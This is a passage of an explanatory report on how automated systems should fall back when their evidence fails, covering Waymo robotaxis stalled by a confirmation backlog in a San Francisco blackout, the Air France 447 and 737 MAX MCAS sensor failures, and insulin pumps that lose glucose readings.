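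Testing the rule at one dark intersection would not have revealed this problem, because the number of requests in an outage grows with the number of cars in the area. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages, but an unchanged rule can stop working as the company expands.

Each hold also does more harm when many cars are holding at once. One car that waits ten seconds at a quiet crossing does almost no harm, but two hundred waiting cars delay buses and ambulances and leave fewer clear streets for anyone to use instead. As with the supermarket agents that all refused orders at once, a response that is right for one car can be wrong when the whole fleet does the same thing.

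Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to remote staff. Three days after the blackout, Waymo published an explanation that blamed the backlog of confirmation requests. A longer blackout or an earthquake could easily cause both problems, and a car that waits for an answer from remote staff will then be stuck until its connection returns.

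### Letting cars cross with less confirmation

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask for confirmation less often. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars in it more reason to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without asking. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the invented example, cutting requests by a quarter would be enough to stop the backlog from growing.

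A signal can look dark because it has no power, or because glare or a tall lorry is hiding a working lamp. If the hidden lamp is red, proceeding is dangerous because drivers on the other road have a green light and won't stop. Suppose that on an ordinary day half of the signals that look dark really are off. If real outages are a hundred times as common inside the marked region, about 99% of dark-looking signals there are off, and asking a human to confirm each one is much less useful. But the mark is misleading on a street at the edge of the region that never lost power, or one where power has just returned, so it needs accurate boundaries and frequent updates.

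How long a car should wait for confirmation depends on the risk of crossing without it and the cost of delaying others. Suppose one unconfirmed crossing in 100,000 causes a crash that costs 500,000 dollars, which averages 5 dollars per crossing. If a stopped car costs others 2 dollars a minute, it should wait up to two and a half minutes for a confirmation that removes the risk. In gridlock, where the delay might cost 10 dollars a minute, it should wait up to 30 seconds.

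The 7,000 crossings are too few to show whether a crash rate of one in 100,000 is realistic. Even if none of them caused a crash, we could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one in 2,300. At that rate, the average loss per crossing would be 217 dollars, and waiting more than 20 minutes would be justified even in gridlock. The crossings where the software asks for help are also presumably harder than average.

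Waymo could get better evidence by using its records to compare what the car would have done alone with what the remote worker advised for each request. If workers almost never overrule the car inside a blackout region, and are not just approving by reflex as many of Anthropic's testers did, the confirmations add little there. If they overrule it once in a few hundred crossings, Waymo should keep the confirmations and find another way to shorten the queue.

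### Fleet limits, suspension, reserves and time limits

| Remedy | Effect on the invented queue of 800 cars | If the mobile network also fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the fleet | At 600 cars, staff can just keep up | Fewer cars get stuck | Fewer rides every day |
| Suspend early | Requests fall once cars have parked | Cars may not receive the order | Passengers lose rides during an emergency |
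| Call in reserve staff | Forty staff can just keep up | No help | Paying people to be on call |
| Limit each car's wait | Cars leave the queue without an answer | Still works | Some unconfirmed manoeuvres |

The right fleet limit depends on the number of staff. If s is the number of staff, a the answers each gives per hour, and r the requests per car per hour in the worst conditions the company plans for, the fleet should be no larger than:

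N = s × a ÷ r

If 30 staff each answer 60 requests an hour and each car makes three, the limit is 600 cars. In practice it should be lower, because requests arrive unevenly. The estimate is also uncertain because nobody has measured r for an earthquake. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants companies to have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. A permit condition that tied fleet size to the number of available staff would combine the two ideas. A company could meet it by hiring people or by improving the software so that cars ask less often.

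Suspending service works best when there is a warning, and Waymo has begun to do it earlier. On 18 November 2026 it paused San Francisco service during a storm, but only after several cars had caused traffic jams at flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Four days later, the city's mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to pause again, this time before heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

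Blackouts come without a forecast, so Waymo has to choose what triggers a suspension. Suspending at noon, when the first signals failed, would have lost five hours of service that was running well. Waiting for the surge in requests at 5 pm would have brought the suspension forward by at most 55 minutes, though the backlog was growing during that time. Waymo's new alert responds to the surge. It might be better to use both triggers, calling in reserve staff when many signals fail and suspending service when waits pass a minute or so.

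Suspending robotaxi service also does harm, and the harm grows as people come to depend on robotaxis. The local train and light-rail systems had to cut services during the blackout too. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco (*San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026) that keeping robotaxis away from major events may work in the short term but not permanently, because hospital staff and night workers still have to travel.

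Of the four remedies, only a time limit on the wait needs no human help while the car is waiting. After a minute or two without an answer, a car at the stop line could turn right, which requires a clear view of fewer lanes than driving straight across, and then park. A car already inside the intersection would have to clear it first. Cars that stopped at the same time would reach their limits together and might all try to park on the same street, so the software should stagger the limits.

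Smith's argument about automation levels supports the same conclusion. A Level 4 car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, and Smith argues that one that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3. Waymo has a way to clear a lane, but it depends on staff. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US workers can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, and that as of February they had done so only in training. In a backlog, the car would also have to wait for a free worker to send that prompt.

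A company could use all four, but the time limit should come last because it still works when staff can't respond and the network is down.

### Mass stoppages and new rules in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, and the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some cars stalled on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The phrase "system failure" is too vague to tell whether the cars were waiting for remote staff, so the stoppage is not evidence about queues, but it shows that a fleet can stop all at once without a blackout or other outside emergency. China then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to strengthen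 their safety reviews (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026).

California changed its rules on 28 April. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local emergency officials close an area to robotaxis, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

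The 30-second rule addresses the time dispatchers spent on hold, but it covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from cars. A company could comply by moving staff from the cars' queue to the hotline, which would leave more cars blocking the road.

A new reporting rule has a similar gap. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must report every "immobilization", including whether several of their cars stopped at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Under that definition, more than 96% of the long stops in the blackout would go unreported, because the cars eventually drove on. The CPUC collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally claims confidentiality for its figures. San Francisco has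 asked for the number, length and location of these stops so it can plan for emergencies.

The city also wanted the CPUC to give priority to emergency plans that scale with fleet size, while Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety issue for the commission to address. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, covers permits, exemptions and airports but not the blackout. State legislators went further and sent the governor a bill, SB 1246, at about the same time. A version summarised by CalMatters would require enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote assistance sessions a company might need at once. That would prevent a shortage of connections, but a waiting car also needs someone available to answer.

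U.S. Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff and then called for federal oversight, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Fixing the response to dark signals did not prevent other mass stoppages. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of charge and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The city's mayor wrote to the state that the manual overrides that let emergency workers move a car had reportedly not worked as designed. He asked for proof that robotaxis could handle large-scale incidents.

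In November, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The order took the cars off the roads where they had been having trouble but let them keep driving on city streets.

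## Aircraft whose sensors disagree: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike a robotaxi, an airliner in flight can't stop and wait for help, because its wings hold it up only while air flows over them fast enough and at a suitable angle. After a fault, the pilots or the automation must keep controlling it until it lands, which may take hours over an ocean.

Designers of aircraft automation have to decide who or what will fly the aircraft when its sensors disagree. In 2009, the automation on an Airbus A330 correctly detected that its speed readings were unreliable and handed control to two pilots, who lost control within a minute. In 2018 and 2019, a control function on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft relied on a single faulty sensor in each and kept pushing the nose down until they crashed. The automation on both models followed fixed rules that engineers had written and was not AI.

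### Majority votes and disagreements

The A330 measures its speed with three separate systems. Each uses a Pitot probe, a small tube that faces the oncoming air, and calculates speed by comparing the pressure in the tube with the pressure of the surrounding air. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three values. If the systems read 275, 274 and 120 knots, the middle value is 274, so the faulty reading has no effect. The computers then discard the outlier and average the other two.

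When only two airspeed readings are left and they disagree, there is no majority to follow. If one is 275 knots and the other 120, at least one must be wrong, but the numbers alone don't show which. Their average, 197.5, matches neither. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency, the A330's computers reject both readings in this situation. They also stop relying on the speed they are using if it falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

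Voting protects against sensors that fail separately. Suppose each of three probes fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others. At least two would then fail together on about one flight in 330,000. But ice can block all three at once. If that happens on one flight in 10,000, it is more than thirty times as common as two or more probes failing independently, and a fourth probe of the same type would hardly help. Blocked probes can even give the same wrong speed.

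### Air France 447, second by second

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. A few hours later it was cruising at 35,000 feet in cloud over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably collected inside the Pitot probes faster than the heaters could clear them. Such blockages usually last a minute or two.

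The table counts seconds from 2:10:05 UTC, when the autopilot disconnected.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects and the copilot in the right seat takes the controls |
| 3 | Automatic thrust control disconnects at about this time |
| 5 and 8 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The left display shows a correct speed again, 223 knots |
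| 45 | The other copilot starts calling the captain |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 61 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
| 97 | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

In its normal control mode, an A330 won't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. This protection depends on reliable airspeed readings. When the computers rejected the readings, they switched to a mode called alternate law, which warns of a stall but doesn't prevent one. A stick movement that had been safe a second earlier could now stall the aircraft. The stick also controlled roll more directly than before.

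A gust rolled the aircraft to the right just as the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying responded with large left and right movements and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and slowed by about 50 knots. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

At cruising speed, the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers the stall warning. If the angle increases much further, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. When the continuous stall warning began, the pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled back on the stick.

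### A warning that stopped during the stall

The A330's stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack. These sensors are unreliable in very slow airflow, so the aircraft's computers treat their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. The warning then stops, which prevents false alarms.

By the time the captain returned, the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the measured speeds were falling sharply. The stall warning stopped within seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled. The system could not determine whether the wing was stalled, but the pilots heard the same silence they would have heard if it wasn't. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. Anyone who took silence to mean safety could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

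The cockpit displays were also misleading. The flight director is a pair of crossbars that show a pilot which way to steer. The bars disappear when the computers have too few usable airspeed readings, and return automatically when two readings agree. They disappeared and returned several times during the flight. For ten seconds, starting 21 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires pilots to switch the bars off, but neither copilot did.

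### What disconnecting the autopilot prevented

An autopilot that acts on a false speed reading can cause a stall. BEA describes the 1996 crash of a Birgenair Boeing 757, in which a blocked Pitot probe made the captain's display read 350 knots. The aircraft was actually flying slower, but the autopilot raised the nose and the automatic throttle reduced thrust to slow it down. The aircraft lost speed and altitude and crashed into the sea.

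False low readings are dangerous too, because an autopilot may move the control surfaces in ways that don't suit the real speed. Investigators studied thirteen other cases in which A330s or similar A340s had unreliable speed readings while cruising. In two of them, the automatic thrust control stayed connected, and engine speed swung between 48% and 100%. Disconnecting the automation was therefore reasonable.

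The disconnection was a problem because it left the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, in an unfamiliar control mode, while working out what had failed. But the aircraft was not yet in immediate danger. In a simulation of the first minute, with nobody moving the stick, it gradually rolled to one side but its pitch and altitude changed little. The pilots had some time, though nothing in the cockpit made that obvious.

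### How the original MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, they make the pilot's control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When a pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the angle of attack gets too high, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

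Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration then grounded the MAX. Its final review, FAA (2020), found that in both crashes MCAS acted on a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor.

The original MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, which took about nine seconds. A pilot could reverse the movement with an electric switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the sensor still read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. It moved the stabilizer by another full step regardless of its current position. If a pilot undid 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees out of place after four rounds. Eventually, pulling back on the column could not hold the nose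 up.

A repair had left the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft miscalibrated. The aircraft's computers could detect a broken wire in a sensor, but this sensor's wiring was intact, so they marked its wrong readings as "valid". The false "no known allergies" entry in a hospital record was a similar problem, because any working lookup would have returned it.

### How Boeing changed MCAS

The revised software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for longer than a set time, it turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the limit because working sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage can differ a little due to manufacturing tolerances and brief changes in the airflow. A lower limit would turn MCAS off needlessly, while a higher one would let more bad readings through.

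| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | One | Two, compared with each other |
| Repeated commands | Possible five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch | One per episode of high angle of attack |
| Total movement | Another full step each time | Stops while the column alone can still keep the aircraft level |
| Alert that the sensors disagree | Worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge | Standard |

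When the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or less, the software uses the middle value among their readings and its own previous result. This reduces the effect of small fluctuations, but the previous result isn't a third sensor reading, so the software can still choose a faulty value. For example, if the true angle falls from 10 degrees to 3 while a faulty sensor reads 8, the software uses 8 because it is the middle of 3, 8 and 10. The limits on how far and how often MCAS can act therefore still matter when the sensors appear to agree.

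As an exception to the two-sensor rule, MCAS keeps running on one sensor if the computers detect that the other sensor's circuit has failed. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely unlikely, and because MCAS could then give only one command of at most 2.5 degrees. That argument is reasonable if the failures are independent, but they would not be if one bird strike damaged both sensors. The limit on movement would still apply in that case.

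Boeing also made the two flight-control computers check each other's stabilizer commands. A safety review had found that a very rare computer fault could move the stabilizer and require the pilots to respond quickly. The new check can stop faulty commands without waiting for the pilots.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the new flight-control and display software mandatory. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the alert for disagreeing sensors among the required changes. The alert appears when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. With a steady difference of 7 degrees, MCAS would turn off and a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light would come on, but the alert identifying the cause would not appear.

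### Why one function could be turned off safely and the other couldn't

The original MCAS acted on sensor data that nothing had checked. The A330's computers checked their sensor data and stopped using it, but the pilots couldn't take over successfully. These cases don't justify a rule that aircraft automation should always continue, or always disconnect, when its sensors disagree.

MCAS is needed only in unusual manoeuvres, such as a tight turn or an approach to a stall. Flight tests confirmed that the MAX can continue and land safely without it. By the earlier comparison of harms, turning MCAS off is the better choice, because a needless nose-down command can be fatal, while losing MCAS for one flight does little harm. The "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light doesn't require the pilots to do anything.

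When an autopilot disconnects in cruise, the pilots must take over at once. Disconnecting it prevents it from steering by false airspeeds but adds the risk that the pilots will make a mistake, so it is safe only if they can take over successfully.

### The role of training and displays

Some would argue that the crews' actions, not the fallback rules, determined whether these flights ended safely. In all thirteen similar events that BEA studied, the autopilot disconnected, but the pilots kept the aircraft within safe limits. They generally held a cruising attitude or descended to increase their margin from a stall. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same sensor fault, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely.

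Training clearly matters, but these events don't show that the pilots had learned the right response. The investigators found no sign that any of the thirteen crews carried out the memorised steps for unreliable speed. All three Air France pilots had practised for this in a simulator in the 2008–2009 training season. The thirteen cases also include only flights with enough recorded data, so we can't use them to estimate how often such a handover fails.

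In 2003, another A330, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM, came closer to the Air France accident. After ice blocked at least two probes, both pilots pulled the nose up and the stall warning sounded several times. They responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The response to the warning may therefore have mattered more than avoiding the first mistake of pulling the nose up.

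After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded from the aircraft's previous flight that an average crew could handle the fault with existing procedures. One crew had managed it and another had not, which was too little evidence to judge what an average crew could do. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure while work on a permanent fix continued. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later.

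The false sensor reading also set off other cockpit warnings, and the FAA counted excessive workload among the causes of both MAX crashes. One warning was the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to signal a stall. Regulators considered letting pilots stop a false stick shaker warning by pulling a circuit breaker, but the FAA rejected the idea. In 42 simulator tests, pilots couldn't reach the breaker with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. Pulling a wrong breaker could stop the shaking but create other hazards that were hard to detect.

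Pilots must now train in a simulator for MCAS activation, a runaway stabilizer and a false angle-of-attack reading after takeoff. Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures. The FAA also required software changes so that safety after a stabilizer fault would not depend on how quickly pilots completed a procedure. Only four crews took part in the tests of how airline pilots used the new design, so it was sensible not to rely on training alone.

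### What a workable handover needs

A handover has to leave enough time for a person to understand the situation and respond. On Air France 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The captain reached the cockpit 52 seconds after the first call. He responded much faster than the people Waymo's cars were waiting for during the San Francisco blackout, but the aircraft had already stalled. Either the person taking over must already be ready, or the aircraft must be able to fly safely without them until they are.

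The person also needs a clear account of what has failed, what still works and what to do next. The A330's message screen has seven lines, and the fault produced a series of messages about systems that had stopped working. The pilots had to work out for themselves how these related to the speed readings. One copilot recognised within 11 seconds that the speeds were gone, but neither copilot used the right procedure. Pilots in some similar events didn't use the procedure for "unreliable" speeds because they were certain that the speeds were wrong. A better message would name the fault and the first action together, such as "Airspeed wrong. Hold pitch and thrust."

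BEA adds that pilots must practise the first steps until they can do them before they fully understand the problem, and that nothing else in the cockpit should suggest a different action. The stall warning and the steering bars did suggest a different action. The investigators also cite research suggesting that people under heavy workload may miss a sound that conflicts with what they see, so adding another alarm may not help.

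The third requirement is stable behaviour while the person works out what to do. Airbus's procedure has pilots set a known pitch (the investigators mention 5 degrees) and thrust from memory, then look up more exact values. Neither setting depends on the Pitot probes, so the procedure follows the rule, which Cruise's pullover broke, that a fallback should need less evidence than the action it replaces.

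The A330 already did part of this automatically. When automatic thrust control disconnected, the engines stayed at their last setting and a chime sounded every five seconds until a pilot took over. An autopilot could in principle hold the pitch in the same way, using motion sensors that don't rely on measurements of the outside air. This mode would need careful testing, because the thrust might lock at a setting too low for the chosen pitch.

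Restoring the automation needs as much care as withdrawing it. In seven of the thirteen similar events, pilots re-engaged the autopilot while the problem continued. In two of those, they could do so because two airspeed readings agreed, although both were wrong. In twelve of the thirteen, the A330 stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. This avoids restoring protections based on false readings, but it also keeps them off after the probes clear, as happened on Air France 447.

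A computer could check the airspeeds against an independent estimate based on ground speed, wind and temperature, but the A330 calculates wind and temperature partly from the Pitot probes. With a blocked probe, a 30-knot headwind can appear as a 249-knot tailwind. The check would have to use wind and temperature readings saved before the blockage, which should be good enough for a minute or two but would become less reliable as the aircraft flew on.

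## Automated insulin delivery when glucose readings stop

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood, so they need a supply of it day and night. An automated insulin delivery system provides it through a pump on the body. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes and sends the reading wirelessly to the pump. An algorithm adjusts how much insulin the pump delivers, though the user still has to enter meals.

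Most adjustments are to basal insulin, a steady trickle that covers the body's needs between meals. A larger single dose, for food or high glucose, is a bolus. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ Technology User Guide* (2022) describes one algorithm, Control-IQ, which predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the pump delivers the basal rate the user has programmed for that time of day. If the prediction is higher, the pump delivers more. If it is lower, the pump delivers less, and may stop if the prediction is under 70. If the prediction reaches 180, the pump can add a bolus of up to 6 units, at most once an hour.

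In automated insulin delivery, each dose is like an action that a safety gate must verify, and the glucose reading is the evidence. If the sensor loses contact with the pump, the system can't verify the next dose, and another is due five minutes later.

### Why the pump can neither carry on nor stop

Suppose the last reading was 150 mg/dL and the user then goes for a run, which lowers glucose by 2 mg/dL a minute. After 20 minutes it is 110, which is harmless. After 40 minutes it is 70, the bottom of the usual target range, and after 48 minutes it is 54, which doctors consider seriously low. A pump that still relied on the reading of 150 would have kept delivering insulin. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) warns that falsely high readings can lead to seizures, loss of consciousness or death, and an old reading that is now too high can have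 the same effect.

Stopping insulin is also dangerous, but the harm develops more slowly. These pumps use only rapid-acting insulin, which wears off within a few hours. The body then burns fat instead of glucose and produces acids called ketones. If enough ketones build up, usually over several hours, they cause ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, advises pump users to check for ketones and replace the infusion set (the part that carries insulin under the skin) if unexplained high glucose persists, for instance above 300 mg/dL for more than two hours.

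An insulin pump can therefore stop for an hour but not overnight, so manufacturers have built in fallbacks that change as the gap in readings gets longer.

### The fallbacks in three systems

Control-IQ keeps adjusting insulin for up to 20 minutes after it loses contact with the sensor, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology*. The pump then delivers the user's programmed rate, up to 3 units an hour, until contact returns. Someone with a programmed rate of 4 units an hour would get 3, and would have to turn Control-IQ off to get the full rate.

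The Omnipod 5 also waits 20 minutes, then enters a state called "Automated: Limited". Every five minutes, it compares the user's programmed rate with an "adaptive rate" and delivers the lower one. It calculates the adaptive rate from the user's total daily insulin over the past few weeks. If the algorithm had already paused insulin when the readings stopped, the pause can last up to an hour in total.

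When glucose readings stop, the MiniMed 780G switches to "Safe Basal", a rate that its algorithm sets without using current glucose. According to MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature*, automation may stop after four hours of insulin delivery based on past doses instead of readings. The pump then uses the user's programmed rates. The limit was only 90 minutes on an earlier model, the 770G, according to Medtronic's *Safe Basal*. Neither kind of rate responds to glucose, so the longer limit mainly affects which fixed rate the user gets and how soon they have to act.

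| System | Delivery without readings | Alert | What restores automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | After 20 minutes, the programmed rate, up to 3 units an hour | An out-of-range alert, which Tandem advises users to keep on | A new sensor reading |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, the lower of two rates; an existing pause can last an hour | An alarm after one hour, then repeats | A new sensor reading |
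| MiniMed 780G | Safe Basal for up to four hours, then programmed rates | Alerts that may escalate to a siren | After automation has stopped, a finger-prick reading |

The last column matters most at night. Suppose a 780G loses its sensor at midnight and regains it at 5 am. If automation stopped at about 4 am, the pump stays on programmed rates until the user tests their blood glucose, perhaps at 7. The test guards against resuming on a faulty sensor, but waiting for it leaves this user without automation for two more hours. A Control-IQ or Omnipod 5 pump would have resumed automation at 5 without waking anyone.

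### A lost signal at two in the morning

The hardest case is a signal that disappears just after a low reading. The timeline below applies the Omnipod 5's rules to an invented user with a programmed rate of 0.9 units an hour and an adaptive rate of 0.6.

| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The sensor reads 58 mg/dL, and the pump withholds the next dose | Block, on a valid reading |
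| 02:05 | No reading arrives, and insulin stays off | Hold |
| 02:20 | The app shows "Limited", and insulin stays off | Hold |
| 03:00 | Insulin restarts at 0.6 units an hour, and the first alarm sounds | Degrade and escalate |
| 03:15 | The alarm sounds again | Escalate |
| 03:20 | The user wakes, measures 95 mg/dL with a finger prick and acknowledges the alarm | A person checks |
| 03:40 | Readings return, and the algorithm adjusts doses again | Normal operation |

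At 03:00 the pump starts giving insulin to someone whose last known glucose was low. This can still be the better choice, because the harm from withholding insulin grows with time. Suppose giving a basal dose while the user is low has a harm of 100, and withholding insulin from someone who needs it has a harm of 5 in the first hour and 40 in the second, as missed doses add up. The pump should withhold insulin only if the chance that the user is low exceeds D / (D + H), the earlier formula, which gives about 5% in the first hour and 29% in the second. Just after a reading of 58, the chance is far above 5%, so the pump should withhold insulin. After an hour without insulin, the chance may have fallen to 20%, which is below 29%, so restarting is better.

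Control-IQ has a shorter wait. If it had also stopped insulin at 02:00, it would have returned to the programmed 0.9 units an hour at 02:20 and delivered 0.6 units by 03:00. If one unit lowers this user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, those 0.6 units could lower it by up to 30 mg/dL, a large drop for someone who started at 58. But if the reading of 58 was false, the earlier restart would have been better. The best length for the pause therefore depends on how often a low reading just before a lost signal is genuine.

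The Omnipod 5's alarm could come sooner. It sounds as insulin restarts, so a sleeping user can't check their glucose before the first dose. The doses are small, and in the 20 minutes this user took to respond, the pump delivered about 0.2 units. An alarm at 02:20 would have left 40 minutes to check, but it would also wake people for short gaps that end on their own, such as those that can occur when someone lies in a position that blocks the signal between sensor and pump.

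The user may also be able to find the missing readings. Some sensors send readings to a separate phone app as well as to the pump, and Insulet advises users of Dexcom sensors to check whether that app is still receiving them.

### What US rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this kind of algorithm an interoperable automated glycemic controller. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers to document that "safe therapy is maintained" when communication with a connected device is interrupted, lost or re-established. Their tests must show that the system properly handles and logs any commands, malfunctions or blockages that occur while communication is down. The log must also record alarms, users' acknowledgements, and each loss or return of communication. The rule sets no time limits or fallback doses, so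 manufacturers can choose different ones.

A separate condition requires the controller to keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified limits. The controller may also use readings only from sensors that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative. These conditions would deal with an impossible reading of 5,000 mg/dL, but not with a plausible reading of 180 from someone whose glucose is really 80. For example, Tandem Diabetes Care warns that hydroxyurea, a drug for some cancers and sickle cell anaemia, makes sensors read too high and can lead the system to deliver too much insulin.

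The Omnipod 5 has a partial check for plausible but wrong readings. If it has paused insulin for a long time, or delivered the maximum, and the readings have barely changed, it sounds an alarm and displays an instruction to test blood glucose. If the alarm follows a long pause in insulin, newer versions also enter the Limited state until the user acknowledges it. The safeguard then depends on the user noticing the alarm and responding correctly, as it did with the pilots of the 737 MAX, though the user usually has more time.

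### What the Omnipod 5 trial found

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the main trial of the Omnipod 5's algorithm. At 17 US clinics, 240 people aged 6 to 70 spent two weeks on their usual treatment and then 13 weeks on the system. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children under 14, and from 64.7% to 73.9% in older participants. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the past few months, fell from 7.67% to 6.99% in the children and from 7.16% to 6.78% in the older participants. The trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention participants received.

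Participants spent about 95% of the time in Automated Mode and roughly 70 minutes a day outside it. These figures don't show how long the pumps went without glucose readings. Insulet's manual defines Limited as a state within Automated Mode, so the 95% may include time without readings. The other 5% may include time when people chose to run the pump manually.

The trial recorded three cases of severe low glucose. The investigators attributed none of them to the automated dosing or a malfunction. One person developed ketoacidosis after a suspected failure at the site where insulin enters the body. One case among 240 people in 13 weeks is compatible with a true rate from 0.04 to 9 cases per 100 people per year. The trial also excluded anyone who had had ketoacidosis or a severe low in the previous six months. The FDA concluded that the trial was too small to detect differences in the rates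 of these events, and said it would order a follow-up study once the product was on sale.

The trial does give a rough idea of what a user loses without automation. Participants aged 14 or over who already used a pump spent 66% of the time in the target range before the switch and 74% after it. Their median time below 70 mg/dL fell from 1.93% to 1.16%. Their old treatment was worse, but they had lived with it for years. But nearly all participants had used a glucose sensor before, so many could probably see their readings and correct their doses. Someone whose sensor has failed has to rely on finger pricks, which they can't do while asleep. In children, the biggest improvement was also overnight, when time in range rose from 55.3% to 78.1%, so losing automation for a night probably worsens their glucose control more than losing it for a day.

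### When the preset rate is the wrong dose

A preset rate is a reasonable fallback if the pump's stored settings are right. Unlike Cruise's pullover, it requires less evidence than the action it replaces, an adjusted dose, because the pump needs only a clock and those settings to deliver it.

Programmed basal rates can go out of date without anyone noticing. MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology* explains that the 780G's programmed rates have no effect on automated delivery. A user's needs could change during a year on automation, and if the sensor then failed, the pump would deliver basal rates set a year earlier. According to MiniMed, the pump can show a warning if the programmed rates would deliver more than the user typically needs. Control-IQ uses the programmed rates as the starting point for its everyday adjustments, so a bad setting is more likely to show up while the sensor is still working.

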